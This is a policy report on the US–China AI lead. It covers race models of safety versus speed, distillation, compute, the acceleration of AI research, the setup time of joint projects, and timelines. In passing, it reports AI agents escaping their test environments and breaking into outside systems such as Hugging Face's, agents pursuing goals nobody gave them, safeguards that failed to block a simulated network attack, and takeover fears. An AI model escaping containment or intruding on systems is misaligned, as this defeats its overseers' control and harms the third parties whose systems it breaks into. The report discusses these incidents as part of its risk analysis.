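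The middle powers trail both countries. In Epoch AI's data, Mistral Medium 3, a French model released in May 2025, scored 135. American models had passed that score 8 to 10.5 months earlier.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected organisations, and it released a comparable model, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. If the February version was about as good as the one announced in April, a comparison of products on sale in early June would have missed an advance that was already fifteen weeks old.

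Including Mythos Preview makes the lead look longer. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, against 155.5 for Kimi K3. It projects that a Chinese model will reach 161 in March 2027 if the overall Chinese trend continues, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On the steeper trends of Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese company, this would happen in the last days of December 2026, about eight and a half months after the announcement. The wait is between five and eight months if counted from the release of Kimi K3 in July, which is closer to the definition of a lead.

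According to the same analysis, American companies were probably holding back better models in July because they were unsure what the law would let them release. The analysis also includes a guess that they test for safety more thoroughly than Chinese companies, and the resulting delay could hide another month of their lead. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too. A joint project would know exactly how good its own models were but would have to guess at the outsider's, perhaps with help from its intelligence services. If it cautiously assumed that its lead was smaller than it really was, it would give up precautions it had time to take.

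### What narrows the gap

Moonshot and its Chinese competitors stay only months behind companies with far more compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two of those competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay looks for methods that help poorer companies more than richer ones, since only those can narrow the gap.

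Published research helps both followers and leaders. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, even though DeepMind had published little about it. But even a follower that understands a new method immediately has to train a model with it, which may take three months, and the leader keeps advancing during that time. American companies also read Chinese papers. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, credits the Chinese policy of publishing code and weights with keeping Chinese developers close to the frontier despite their shortage of chips, because each developer can build on the others' work.

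Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it favours the follower, because only the follower has a stronger model to copy. It needs little data. Researchers used around 4 billion tokens (word fragments) to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, whereas MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 80 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73 per cent, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 29 per cent.

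Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models often do worse outside the tests their makers had in mind. Reasoning ability also needs large-scale training by trial and error, which the follower must still do. Leading companies could also keep their best models to themselves.

Large-scale copying has become a diplomatic issue. SCSP reports that Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of conducting at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic alleges that operators linked to Alibaba accounted for 28.8 million of these between 22 April and 5 June 2026, about 640,000 a day. It also alleges that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

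On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). SCSP agrees that it is standard but objects to the use of false accounts and disguised locations.

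Sources disagree about how much of the narrowing comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had come closer, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Benchmark scores cannot settle this, as SCSP acknowledges, because they don't separate what a company copied from what its own engineers achieved.

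Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips they could not import by renting them in foreign data centres. Since 19 November 2026, American rules have required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply these companies with significant computing power. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses access to chips abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Moonshot is right, part of China's present position depends on hardware that other countries could deny it.

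### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the trade-off between precautions and speed. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

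A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the next team, and enmity is 0.5. The leader would like a safety level of 0.6. If the follower lets the leader win, the follower's expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just under 0.4, which gives it almost a 40 per cent chance of a success worth 1. It overtakes because that expected payoff of almost 0.4 is higher than 0.3.

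The leader foresees this and cuts its safety to 0.4. Letting the leader win is now worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the follower. Overtaking would require a safety level just under 0.2 and would be worth slightly less, so the follower gives up. The leader wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

In general, if the leader is ahead by Δ, the highest safety level it can choose without provoking the follower is

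s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes full precautions only if its lead is at least as large as e.

The unit of capability in this model is the speed a team gains by dropping every precaution, so the result can be roughly restated in months. If full precautions take T months and the lead is L months, the leader's safety level is L / (T × e), where e is enmity. With a five-month lead and ten months of precautions, the leader takes half of them at an enmity of 1 and can take all of them at 0.5. Whether a lead is large enough therefore depends on how long the precautions take and how much the rivals fear each other's success.

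Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk over all possible leads. With μ and the enmity e both at 1 and every team's capability public, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team figure to 42 per cent. They therefore recommend that teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, as members of a joint project would.

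In the model, knowing more about capabilities can also increase the risk. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the risk is 50 per cent rather than 67. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but a team that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions sharply, and on average the cuts raise the risk more than the care lowers it. By this logic, better public measurements of the gap between the United States and China could make a race more dangerous, though they would also help a coalition that was far ahead, because it would know it could be careful.

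### What the race model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues deliberately kept their model simple and listed possible refinements, such as uncertain information, levels of enmity that vary between pairs of teams, and a contest that unfolds over time. Later work adds some of these. Chance fixes each team's capability in the Armstrong model, whereas in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* a developer's pace depends on its research compute. A lead in chips could then leave room for precautions even if the lead in models were small. AI Futures Project simulates progress month by month and estimates how long particular restrictions would delay particular capabilities.

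Parrack disputes the assumption that precautions always slow development. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, after its agents had escaped from their test environments and broken into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. A laboratory that avoided such accidents by working more slowly might finish just as early. If so, some precautions don't reduce a lead, and the race model overstates how much danger a small lead causes. This argument applies to accidents that a company notices and has to repair, not to flaws that stay hidden until the model is in wide use, and nobody has measured which kind is more common.

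The model also assumes that only the winner's safety matters, but a follower can cause harm with an AI system that is months behind the frontier. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. A lead does not remove this danger, but it gives the coalition time to repair its defences before the outsider has the same capability.

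### Whether the American lead is long enough

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes the United States can slow down and stay ahead. He argued for slowing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown that groups of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet.

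According to the September essay, even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if it were used for research on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend). Amodei considers this time more valuable than a pause would have been in 2023, because researchers can now study models that deceive, cheat and attack computers. Companies in democracies would agree on limits first, and their governments would seek an agreement with China to the extent that they could verify it.

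In November, Amodei added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices could make the risks "very small", but that stopping development would be infeasible and undesirable, since an authoritarian state might then build the technology first. Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve later models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed its next pretraining run, the longest stage of training, by six weeks.

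AI Futures Project replied the next day with *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In it, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". Lifland doesn't expect researchers to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even if AI does much of the research. He therefore recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiating a slowdown with China.

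Lifland also estimates how much time Anthropic's measures would gain. The six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the later run can presumably start with better methods and recover most of the lost time. The waiting periods do more:

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
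|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up as AI development speeds up | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, for every improvement from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of wide distributions, and they come from an organisation that wants a longer slowdown. Even so, a rule that delayed full automation of research by two months would use up only part of a lead of four to eight months. It would also add much less time than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

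Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about the goal. Amodei writes of greatly reducing the risk on the way to powerful AI, while Lifland wants high confidence that superintelligent AI is safe before anyone builds it. Lifland's standard would take longer to meet even if both are right about how fast research goes. Neither supports his figure with a list of problems and the months each would take, and it's hard to see how anyone could, since some of the necessary methods don't exist yet.

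The measured lead is too short to complete the precautions. In the race model's terms, a six-month lead with an enmity of 1 covers a third of them if they take eighteen months and a tenth if they take five years. Amodei's plan can still work without China's agreement if China slows down when the United States does.

How long a lead lasts may depend partly on how much Chinese progress relies on American progress. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the Chinese capabilities that come from domestic chips, talent and data from those that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models in research. They focus on how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. A newsletter essay, *America First*, argues that slower American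 progress would probably slow Chinese open models too, because Kimi K3 clearly borrows from American ones. If China progressed at half its present pace, a six-month lead would last twelve months even if the United States made no further progress.

Nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on American work, and a follower can keep learning from existing models for some time after the leader stops releasing better ones. Parrack proposes instead slowing down only as far as the American advantage in chips allows. The argument would be weaker if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed, and Parrack considers both possibilities.

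If talks with China failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Both sides of the debate would then be using up the American lead to gain time for safety. They disagree about whether to rely on the lead from the start and how much danger would remain once it was gone.

### Whether a lead in models would be decisive

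All of this assumes that it matters greatly who has the best model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* gives a reason to think it does. The length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person, doubles about every four months. A developer with a five-month lead therefore has models that can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as its follower's models can. If this rate continued for a few more years, models would do months of skilled work on their own, and the side that had them first would have an enormous advantage in programming.

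RAND's 2025 commentary argued that such comparisons were the wrong measure because the United States owned many more chips, which would determine how widely it could use AI in its economy and armed forces. Parrack calculates that if both countries had equally good models, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies. If China devoted half its compute to research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China for everything else. It could then assign several AI systems to defend against each one that China used to attack.

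On this view, a coalition could accept losing some of its lead in models, and members would have less reason to cut tests short. The argument is strongest for a joint project that pools its members' chips. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, compared with a national ratio of 9 to 1.

But more copies do not always make up for a weaker model. The American models that took control of the target in about half of the Chrome tests had abilities that Kimi K3 did not show in any of the 41 tests. Running Kimi K3 on nine times as many chips might have produced a few successes, or none. More copies help most clearly with ordinary work that both sides' models can already do.

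China may also have a different goal. Luong describes a strategy in which cheap, open models spread quickly, users improve them, and the improvements attract more users. By March 2026, developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. A country could gain much industrial strength this way while staying six months behind the frontier. If that were all China wanted, its enmity in the race model would be low, and even a short lead would give the coalition time for full precautions. Amodei and Lifland both plan for the possibility that China wants more.

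## How fast a coalition must move to stay ahead

A lead of four to eight months protects a coalition, but precautions tend to use it up. How fast the lead shrinks depends on the coalition's relative speed, which is its rate of progress divided by the outsider's. At a relative speed of 0.8, the coalition takes ten months to do what the outsider does in eight. The formulas below are a simplified model developed for this report, not a published result.

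### Steady progress

Suppose both sides progress at constant rates, and count progress in months of the outsider's work. The outsider then advances by 1 each month and the coalition by s, its relative speed, so the lead changes by s − 1 months per month. At a relative speed of 0.75 the coalition loses a quarter of a month every month, and a six-month lead lasts for 24 months. In general, a coalition with a lead of L months avoids being overtaken for T months if

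s ≥ 1 − L/T

A coalition with a six-month lead needs a relative speed of at least 0.9 to stay ahead for five years. The longer the dangerous period, the less the coalition can slow down. It also can't safely use up its whole lead. If it wants to have three months left at the end of two years to test its final model, it can lose only three months during those two years, which raises the minimum relative speed from 0.75 to 0.875.

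A coalition that begins D months behind draws level within T months if

s ≥ 1 + D/T

A project that starts 12 months behind must average 1.25 times the leader's pace to catch up in four years, the period Leicht gives for a middle-power project. Those four years include the time before the project's data centres open. If the project managed only half the leader's pace in its first year, it would then be 18 months behind and would need to average 1.5 times the leader's pace over the remaining three years.

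During a full pause s is 0, so a pause of p months shortens the lead by p months. Slow work also shortens the lead. A coalition that otherwise works at s = 0.9 and wants a six-month lead to last two years can pause for four months in total. A pause that both sides observe does not shorten the lead. Pause AI, a campaign group, answers worries about China by asking mainly for an international pause under an enforceable treaty.

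A coalition therefore needs as many months of lead as its precautions add to the project, whether the project takes two years or ten. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much time they allow for safety work. A leading company acting alone would use a lead of two to nine months, the US government would secure one to three years, and strong international cooperation would allow ten years. The current American lead is about as long as the one Greenblatt assumes for a single company. An American-led coalition that wanted one to three years would have to lengthen its lead or slow the outsider down.

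Estimates of how much precautions would slow AI development differ enormously, mostly because they assume different precautions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by 1 or 2 per cent. If that meant a coalition moved at 0.98 times its rival's speed, a six-month lead would last 25 years.

The waiting periods that Amodei proposed for new models would reduce a coalition's lead more. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) simulated them with the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both delays are longer than the wait, presumably because the wait recurs with every new model. They are still far short of a year because researchers keep using the best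 model already in use, which is only slightly worse. A coalition with a 60-day wait would lose about four months of its lead over an outsider with no such rule.

Slow decisions could delay a project as much as tests. If a project's board stopped development for one week before each of four major decisions a year, its relative speed would be 0.92, and a six-month lead would run out after six and a half years even if the project took no other precautions. Forethought would let a simple majority settle most questions, with the United States holding 52 per cent of the votes, partly so that the project could decide quickly. Security measures would slow the work further.

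### Copying

So far the outsider's pace has not depended on the coalition. But followers also copy, through distillation, theft and published research, and the further behind they are, the more there is to copy. A simple way to include this is to let the outsider close a fixed share k of the gap every month, on top of its own progress. It is easier now to count progress in months of the coalition's work at full speed. The coalition advances by 1 each month, and the outsider would advance by b without copying. A gap of G months then changes every month by

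1 − b − kG

and stops changing when

G = (1 − b) / k

Suppose the outsider manages half the coalition's pace on its own and closes a tenth of the gap each month by copying. The gap then settles at 0.5 / 0.1, or five months. The outsider has more to copy when the gap is larger, so the gap moves back toward five months whether it starts above or below that level. Half of any difference from five months disappears in about seven months, so the size of the original lead eventually stops mattering.

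If the outsider's own research moves as fast as the coalition's, and it also copies the coalition's work, the coalition's lead shrinks towards zero. If copying closes a tenth of the gap each month, a six-month lead would fall to 1.7 months after a year and half a month after two, leaving the coalition almost no time for precautions.

Copying may explain why Chinese models stayed about seven months behind American ones on average from 2023 to 2025, even though American companies had several times as many chips. But the gap would also have stayed constant if both sides had progressed equally fast without any copying. Measures against copying would widen the gap only under the first explanation. If copying holds the gap at five months, for example, halving the copying rate would double the gap to ten months without any faster research.

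Test scores alone are not enough to determine the copying rate. An outsider would stay seven months behind the coalition if it progressed at 30 per cent of the coalition's pace on its own and closed a tenth of the gap each month by copying, or if those figures were 65 per cent and a twentieth.

A coalition that pauses also keeps its lead longer if the follower depends on copying. Suppose the coalition in the first example, five months ahead, stops completely. In the first month its lead shrinks by a month, half from the outsider's own work and half from copying. As the gap narrows, the outsider has less to copy and slows down, so it takes more than six months to catch up, rather than the five it would take at its initial pace. Copying alone can never take the outsider past the coalition. For the same reason, a middle-power project could get close to the leaders by copying but would need faster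 research of its own to draw level.

The fixed share is the model's crudest assumption. Distillation works only on models that the follower can query, so a coalition would lower k by keeping its best models private. A thief who stole the weights of the coalition's newest model would close almost the whole gap in a day.

### When both sides accelerate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

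The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw signs that they might soon.

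The figure is uncertain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Data from released models alone could fit a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

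Whether a coalition widens its lead by accelerating depends on whether the outsider accelerates too. If the outsider follows the same path six months later, the lead stays at six months, but the gap in capability widens as progress speeds up. A six-month lead equals 7 points on the Epoch index when progress is 14 points a year, and 14 points when progress is twice as fast.

The coalition's lead can look larger than it is while the pace of development is changing. Suppose the coalition is six months ahead and doubles its pace today, and the outsider will do the same when it reaches the coalition's present level in six months. By then the coalition will have done twelve months' work at the old pace and the outsider six, so the gap will have grown from six months' work to twelve. If the coalition then paused for a year-long safety examination, the outsider would need a year to catch up at its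 old pace but only six months at its new one, so it would draw level halfway through.

As development accelerates, a test of fixed length also slows a coalition more. Suppose the coalition spends six months developing each model and then stops for a month to test it, while the outsider skips the test. The coalition then moves at 6/7, or about 0.86, of the outsider's speed. If AI cuts development to three months on both sides and the test still takes a month, that ratio falls to 0.75. Over two years, the coalition loses six months of its lead to testing instead of about three and a half. It would avoid this larger loss only if AI shortened its tests as much as its development.

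Some evidence suggests that rivals are speeding up too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress since 2023 on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Chinese companies also build reasoning models. Kimi K3 trailed by four to five months in July, which gives no sign that Anthropic's faster progress had lengthened the lead among models on sale.

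### When only the leader has the best AI researchers

If Anthropic's doubled pace came mainly from AI that others lacked, the lead should eventually grow. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses the doubled pace to estimate how much AI must be helping the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

Effective compute is the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency, and only efficiency sped up. Suppose, as before, that compute normally grows 4-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grows 12-fold. At twice that pace, it grows 144-fold in a year. Compute still grows 4-fold, so efficiency has to grow 36-fold instead of 3-fold, which is about 3.3 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Cotra uses slightly different assumptions and gets 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of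 the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, doubling the pace of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates the present gain in labour at tenfold, as if each researcher could do ten days' work in one. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

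The same formula gives a rough idea of what exclusive use of the best models would be worth. Suppose AI multiplies research labour tenfold in the coalition, while the outsider's older models multiply it fourfold. Algorithmic progress is then 3.2 times its normal pace in the coalition and twice its normal pace outside. Compute accounts for 56 per cent of normal progress at the rates above and algorithms for 44 per cent, so overall progress is

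- coalition: 0.56 + 0.44 × 3.2 ≈ 1.95 times normal
- outsider: 0.56 + 0.44 × 2 = 1.44 times normal

With two and a half times the research labour, the coalition moves only about 1.35 times as fast as the other side, because both still need compute for experiments and training. At that speed, its lead grows by about four months a year, or it could give up a quarter of its speed to precautions and keep the lead it has. The calculation leaves out copying, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and any difference in chips.

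A coalition has this advantage only while it keeps its best models to itself. Once Anthropic began selling a model comparable to Mythos Preview to the general public, other companies' researchers could work with it too. Commercial release therefore speeds up outsiders as well as earning the developer money. A government-funded project would need that income less.

More chips would add to the advantage. Parrack argues that as AI improves, research speed depends more on compute. If four times the research compute doubles the pace of research, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes, the American compute advantage of 9 to 1 would triple the pace, and a single leading company's advantage of about 3.5 to 1 would nearly double it. This is a good reason to pool chips in a joint project, though real leads have grown much less than these ratios imply, perhaps because of copying.

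The formulas assume steady rates, so they would fail if AI research began to accelerate itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings made the first link look much stronger to Davidson. The second looks somewhat stronger, because Anthropic's pace doubled without a compute shortage stopping it. That counts against the view that compute limits everything, but a shortage could still appear later, or new algorithms could need ever larger training runs. Cotra is more alarmed, and calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

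Even without a self-sustaining loop, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast. If a coalition automated its research before the outsider did, it would extend its lead by one to two months every month. If the outsider automated first, the coalition would move at a third to half of the outsider's speed and would lose a lead worth six months of work at the old pace in three to six months. A coalition that keeps AI out of its own research for safety therefore takes a larger risk as full automation approaches, unless the outsider accepts the same restriction.

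### Buying a lead with larger training runs

A government-backed project could also lengthen its lead by spending more than anyone else. Forethought suggests training runs 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen, so that an American-led project would be far enough ahead to go slowly at crucial points. The larger runs would also make companies more eager to work on the project.

If the outsider's effective compute grows g-fold a year, a run m times larger is worth

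12 × ln m / ln g

months of lead. The answer depends heavily on how fast the outsider is progressing:

| Yearly growth in the outsider's effective compute | Run 3 times larger | Run 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (more compute, no better algorithms) | 9.5 months | 20 months |
| 12-fold (4-fold compute, 3-fold algorithms) | 5 months | 11 months |
| 144-fold (twice as fast as 12-fold) | 2.7 months | 5.6 months |

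The 12-fold row is the most reasonable for ordinary conditions because algorithms do improve. In the last row, where the outsider doubles its pace as METR thinks Anthropic has, a tenfold larger run would gain the project less than half a year. Each figure is a one-time gain. To keep it, the project would have to make every later run 3 or 10 times larger than it would otherwise be, and it would need to get the chips before the outsider caught up.

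The longer a coalition waits, the harder it will be to afford a lead. Forethought estimates that on present trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so one ten times larger would cost $10 trillion. Governments might find even $1 trillion politically difficult, so Forethought would prefer that the coalition start fairly soon. Governments do have some options that companies lack. They could promise to buy a very large number of chips years ahead, which would make it safer for Nvidia and TSMC to expand, and they could commission power plants and lift zoning and environmental restrictions.

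An obvious objection is that a project meant to allow caution would begin by making AI advance faster. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a training run ten times larger produces a given capability 11 months early. If the project then pauses for 11 months, the next advance comes when it would have come without the project. The larger run therefore moves 11 months from before the dangerous system exists to after, without adding any time overall.

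Forethought accepts that its plan would speed up AI, but would gladly accept earlier AGI if developers gained more control, including the ability to stop and start. This trade makes sense if safety researchers learn much more from a powerful model than from a weak one. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* supports this, arguing that five years of well-used slowdown at the right stage could reduce the risk of an AI takeover far more than ten years of slowdown while capabilities are low. A pause that comes too early or accomplishes little can do harm because it uses up the coalition's lead.

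But the exchange is worthwhile only if the project actually stops and its work does not leak. If leaks closed a tenth of the remaining gap each month, an 11-month gain would shrink to about three months within a year. The outsider would have advanced by the other eight months, so a large run with poor security would mostly speed up everyone. Amodei acknowledges a similar tension in Anthropic's strategy, since leading gives a company more influence over others' safety practices but also accelerates the field.

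A large stock of chips creates a further danger. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers a deal in which the United States and China pause software progress while building up enormous amounts of compute. If the deal collapsed, those chips would make an explosion in AI capabilities much faster. A joint project with ten times the usual compute would run a similar risk if it lost control of its models or a member seized the data centres on its territory.

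## How long a coalition takes to set up, and how much time there is

A coalition's relative speed matters only once the coalition exists. Before that, governments have to agree on terms, find the money, hire staff and obtain chips, while companies keep improving their models. Whether the coalition starts in time depends on how long these steps take and how soon AI will be able to do most AI research.

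### How long earlier joint projects took

Four joint projects from other fields give some idea of how long a coalition takes to set up. CERN is Europe's particle physics laboratory, Airbus built airliners to compete with American ones, ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, and Intelsat ran the first global network of communications satellites.

| Project | First proposal | Founding | Time between | First results |
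|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | September 1967 | December 1970 | 3 years | first flight, 1972 |
| Intelsat | autumn 1960 | 1964 | about 4 years | first satellite, 1965 |
| CERN | December 1949 | September 1954 | almost 5 years | first accelerator, 1957 |
| ITER | November 1985 | October 2007 | 22 years | experiments planned for 2034 |

The Airbus count starts with the first agreement between governments, although companies had discussed the aircraft before then.

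Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says Intelsat shows that several countries can jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic importance. In August 1962 the US Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a satellite system with other countries. The United States then negotiated with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, and they signed an agreement in 1964. The United States wanted a small group because it would be faster, and expected developing countries to accept the terms later.

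The founders also signed only interim agreements and promised to renegotiate them. The partners were already running a satellite system together when talks on the permanent agreements opened in February 1969. It still took three conferences and four years before the resulting treaty took effect in February 1973.

The technology was also ready. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the interim agreements existed, and paid other companies to do the building. European governments considered threatening to set up a rival system, but Forethought reports that they realised they lacked the technology, so they settled for the best deal they could get.

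CERN took a similar shortcut. Eleven governments set up a provisional council in February 1952 so planning could begin two and a half years before the permanent convention took effect. Airbus had only two founding governments after Britain left in 1969, while ITER had seven members by the time they signed, and they had argued for more than a year over whether to build it in France or Japan.

An AI coalition could copy Intelsat's small founding group and interim agreement. It would also start with existing technology, but that technology belongs to companies that governments did not create. Forethought notes that governments have been less involved in developing AI than they were in developing satellites. The US government was able to design COMSAT to suit its plan, but it would have to bargain with or compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

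### Delays after the founding

A joint project can also lose time after its founding. ITER's members expected the reactor to start up in about 2016, but the schedule adopted in 2024 puts the first research in 2034. Members supply most of the parts themselves instead of paying into a common budget, because each wants the industrial experience, so parts made on several continents have to fit together.

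ITER doesn't show how much delay comes from sharing the work, because a fusion reactor of that size would be difficult for one country too, and nobody has built a national one to compare it with. But members of an AI project would be just as tempted to hand out work by nationality, and they would compete to host data centres. Intelsat limited this problem by awarding contracts in proportion to a member's investment only if the price and quality were competitive.

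### Chips, buildings and electricity

Unless it rents, a coalition also needs data centres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries and found that time to power matters more than anything else they tested. This is the time from a project's approval until its chips are running. For an American data centre worth about $10 billion over its lifetime, they estimate these losses:

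| Change | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers, mostly passed on to buyers | $172 million |

Chips and servers make up so much of a data centre's cost that electricity usually takes less than a tenth of revenue. Even so, a year's delay costs an investor only about 5.5 per cent of the data centre's value. A government that wanted AI before a certain date would value that year far more than an investor would, so it should be even more willing to pay extra for speed.

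The fastest way to get power is to generate it on site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre in the United States takes 18 months to begin operating with on-site power and 30 months with a grid connection. Their figure for the country is the average, 24 months. The first phase of OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, with 147 megawatts, took only 13 months. All these times exclude early land permits and planning, and the modelled data centre takes another year to reach full capacity.

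The estimates are better for the United States, where they are based on about twenty projects, than for other countries. The ranking of countries is more reliable than the exact number of months. The 100-megawatt data centre is smaller than those that now train frontier models. However, most of the American projects in the sample were far larger than that, and their first phases still opened within about two years on average.

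Joint public projects have moved more slowly so far. In June 2025, Abilene received its first Nvidia chips, and the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its AI Gigafactories, a programme of large computing centres. By December, Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 chips, while the Commission had not yet issued its formal call for proposals. A year after the programme was announced, nobody had begun construction.

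Governments can shorten some of these delays. France has identified sites where developers can build quickly, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster permits for projects that use clean power or invest in the grid. Subsidies alone help less because they don't move a project up the queue for a grid connection.

### When AI might do most AI research

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because they concern different things. The earliest dates come from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November. They forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

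| Milestone | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (a company goal) | OpenAI |
| AGI, by the panel's definition | median 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

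Lifland and colleagues used several methods. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research. The methods agree fairly well, but most of them use data from Anthropic, so a mistake about that company would affect nearly all of them. The redactions in METR's report make such a mistake hard for outsiders to find.

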